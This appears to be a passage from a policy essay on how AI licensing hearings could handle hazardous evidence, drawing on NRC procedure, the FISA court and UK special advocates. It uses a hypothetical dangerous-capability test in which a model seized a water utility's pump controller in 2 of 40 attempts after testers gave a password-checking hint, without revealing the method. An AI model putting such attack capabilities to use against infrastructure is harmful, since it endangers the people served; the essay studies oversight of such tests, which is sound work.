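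The same restriction would be a problem for the water association. Its cleared engineer might see that the developer had tested only one brand of controller and want to ask the association's members which brands they used. If the order forbade the question, the hearing would lose the knowledge the association had to offer. The board could require a short unclassified account of the dispute, so that members knew the argument was about brands of controllers without learning how the model had attacked one.

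Whoever approves the list also has a lot of power over the hearing. A regulator could keep its best-informed critics off the list by calling them security risks, so a refused expert should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. The NRC already lets people appeal an unfavorable background check to an official other than the judges hearing their case.

### Evaluators who report to the board

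A board could also appoint its own independent evaluator to run the model, check the developer's results and tell the judges in a closed session whether the tests were hard enough. Fewer people would see the dangerous details than if every party had an expert. This arrangement would also help an intervenor who has a good question but no money to test the answer.

The NRC's boards can call their own witnesses, but the NRC's digest of its case law describes this as an extraordinary step. A board must first give the parties every fair chance to clarify their testimony, and then explain why it can't reach an informed decision without an independent witness. An AI law should make calling independent witnesses routine, because the parties often won't be able to repeat a developer's tests.

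But an evaluator shouldn't replace the intervenor's expert completely. The developer will point out evaluator mistakes that hurt its case but may keep quiet about those that help it. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, so they have a reason to be lenient if they hope to be invited back. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the evaluators and by making access a condition of the license.

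### When the hazard is information

Suppose the water association gets its test. According to the developer's confidential report, the model took over a pump controller in 2 of 40 attempts, and only after the testers gave it a hint about how the controller checks passwords. The developer argues that the hint made the test unrealistically easy. The association's engineer thinks any competent attacker would already know it.

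The decision may depend entirely on that hint, but nobody can explain it in public without giving it to attackers. The published decision might say only that the board found the test conditions unrealistic. The people who drink the water would have no way to judge whether that was right. The more dangerous a model is, the more of the argument about it has to take place in private, even though the public has more at stake in the decision.

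Disclosing safety evidence is less risky for reactors than for AI models. A description of how a flood might disable a generator does not make a flood more likely, but a detailed account of a model's most dangerous ability could help someone use it.

The secrecy doesn't always have to be permanent. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a board could similarly delay publishing its reasons. But small utilities might take years to replace their controllers, and nobody can issue an update that protects people against a new virus. So each sealed passage should have a review date, and some should stay sealed at every review.

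Experts can also disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked two research teams to leave key details out of their papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials struggled to quickly set up a way to share the details only with people who needed them. The following March, after seeing revised versions, the advisory board supported publishing both papers, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. Since specialists can change their minds within months, a developer's first claim that something is hazardous shouldn't settle the matter. The licensing board should consider each passage separately and let the cleared experts argue for publishing it.

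### Can a closed hearing test evidence?

A closed hearing can test evidence well if somebody in the room has a reason to find mistakes. Otherwise, mistakes can go unnoticed. The US court that approves secret national-security wiretaps usually hears only from the government, and it approved all four of the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. A later check of 25 other applications found apparent errors in every one, although the department judged nearly all of them immaterial.

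The judges on that court were independent and experienced and could ask whatever they liked, but they had no opposing lawyer to tell them which facts were missing. The NRC commissioners who read the Diablo Canyon studies were in much the same position. An AI hearing would therefore benefit more from admitting one opposing expert than from having several more judges read the file.

Even with an opponent present, outsiders can't contribute what they know to a closed hearing. Someone who has never heard of the association might know that the controller has a second password check, but would never learn that the question had come up. The Ninth Circuit pointed out in 2006 that people can supply information without seeing the secret analysis, which suggests a partial remedy. A board could publish a general question, such as how small utilities protect their pump controllers, and send the answers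 to the cleared experts. Some people would guess the confidential issue from a single question, so the board would have to ask about several subjects at once.

### Would the public accept the result?

The moral case for a hearing is partly that people deserve to examine the reasons for a decision. A closed hearing can give those reasons only to a representative, which is still better than giving them to nobody. But most people affected by an AI license would not have chosen that representative, and some would never have heard of the person.

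When the British government proposed extending secret evidence to ordinary civil cases in 2011, 57 of the 69 special advocates, who represent people in closed hearings, signed a response calling such procedures inherently unfair. Those advocates dealt mostly with people who could lose their liberty or be deported, so each individual had more at stake than in a licensing case. But their objection also applies to AI licensing, because a representative who can't consult the people affected may miss an obvious reply to the evidence.

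Jaczko's dissent suggests an easy improvement. He published his criticisms of the staff and the majority without revealing anything that would help someone attack a cask. His criticisms gave people near Diablo Canyon a much better idea of how far to trust the decision than the majority's assurance that it had read the documents. The Santa Maria Sun's *Terrorism isn't a problem for Diablo Canyon, feds say* quoted his complaint that the staff's support for part of their analysis was "remarkably thin."

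An AI law could give every judge and cleared expert the right to publish a statement of this kind. A security officer could check it for dangerous details but couldn't remove criticism. The association's engineer might then write that the board had shown her all the tests, that she thought they were too easy and that two of the three judges disagreed. Her neighbors would learn that someone on their side had seen the hint and was not satisfied, though they still wouldn't know what it was.
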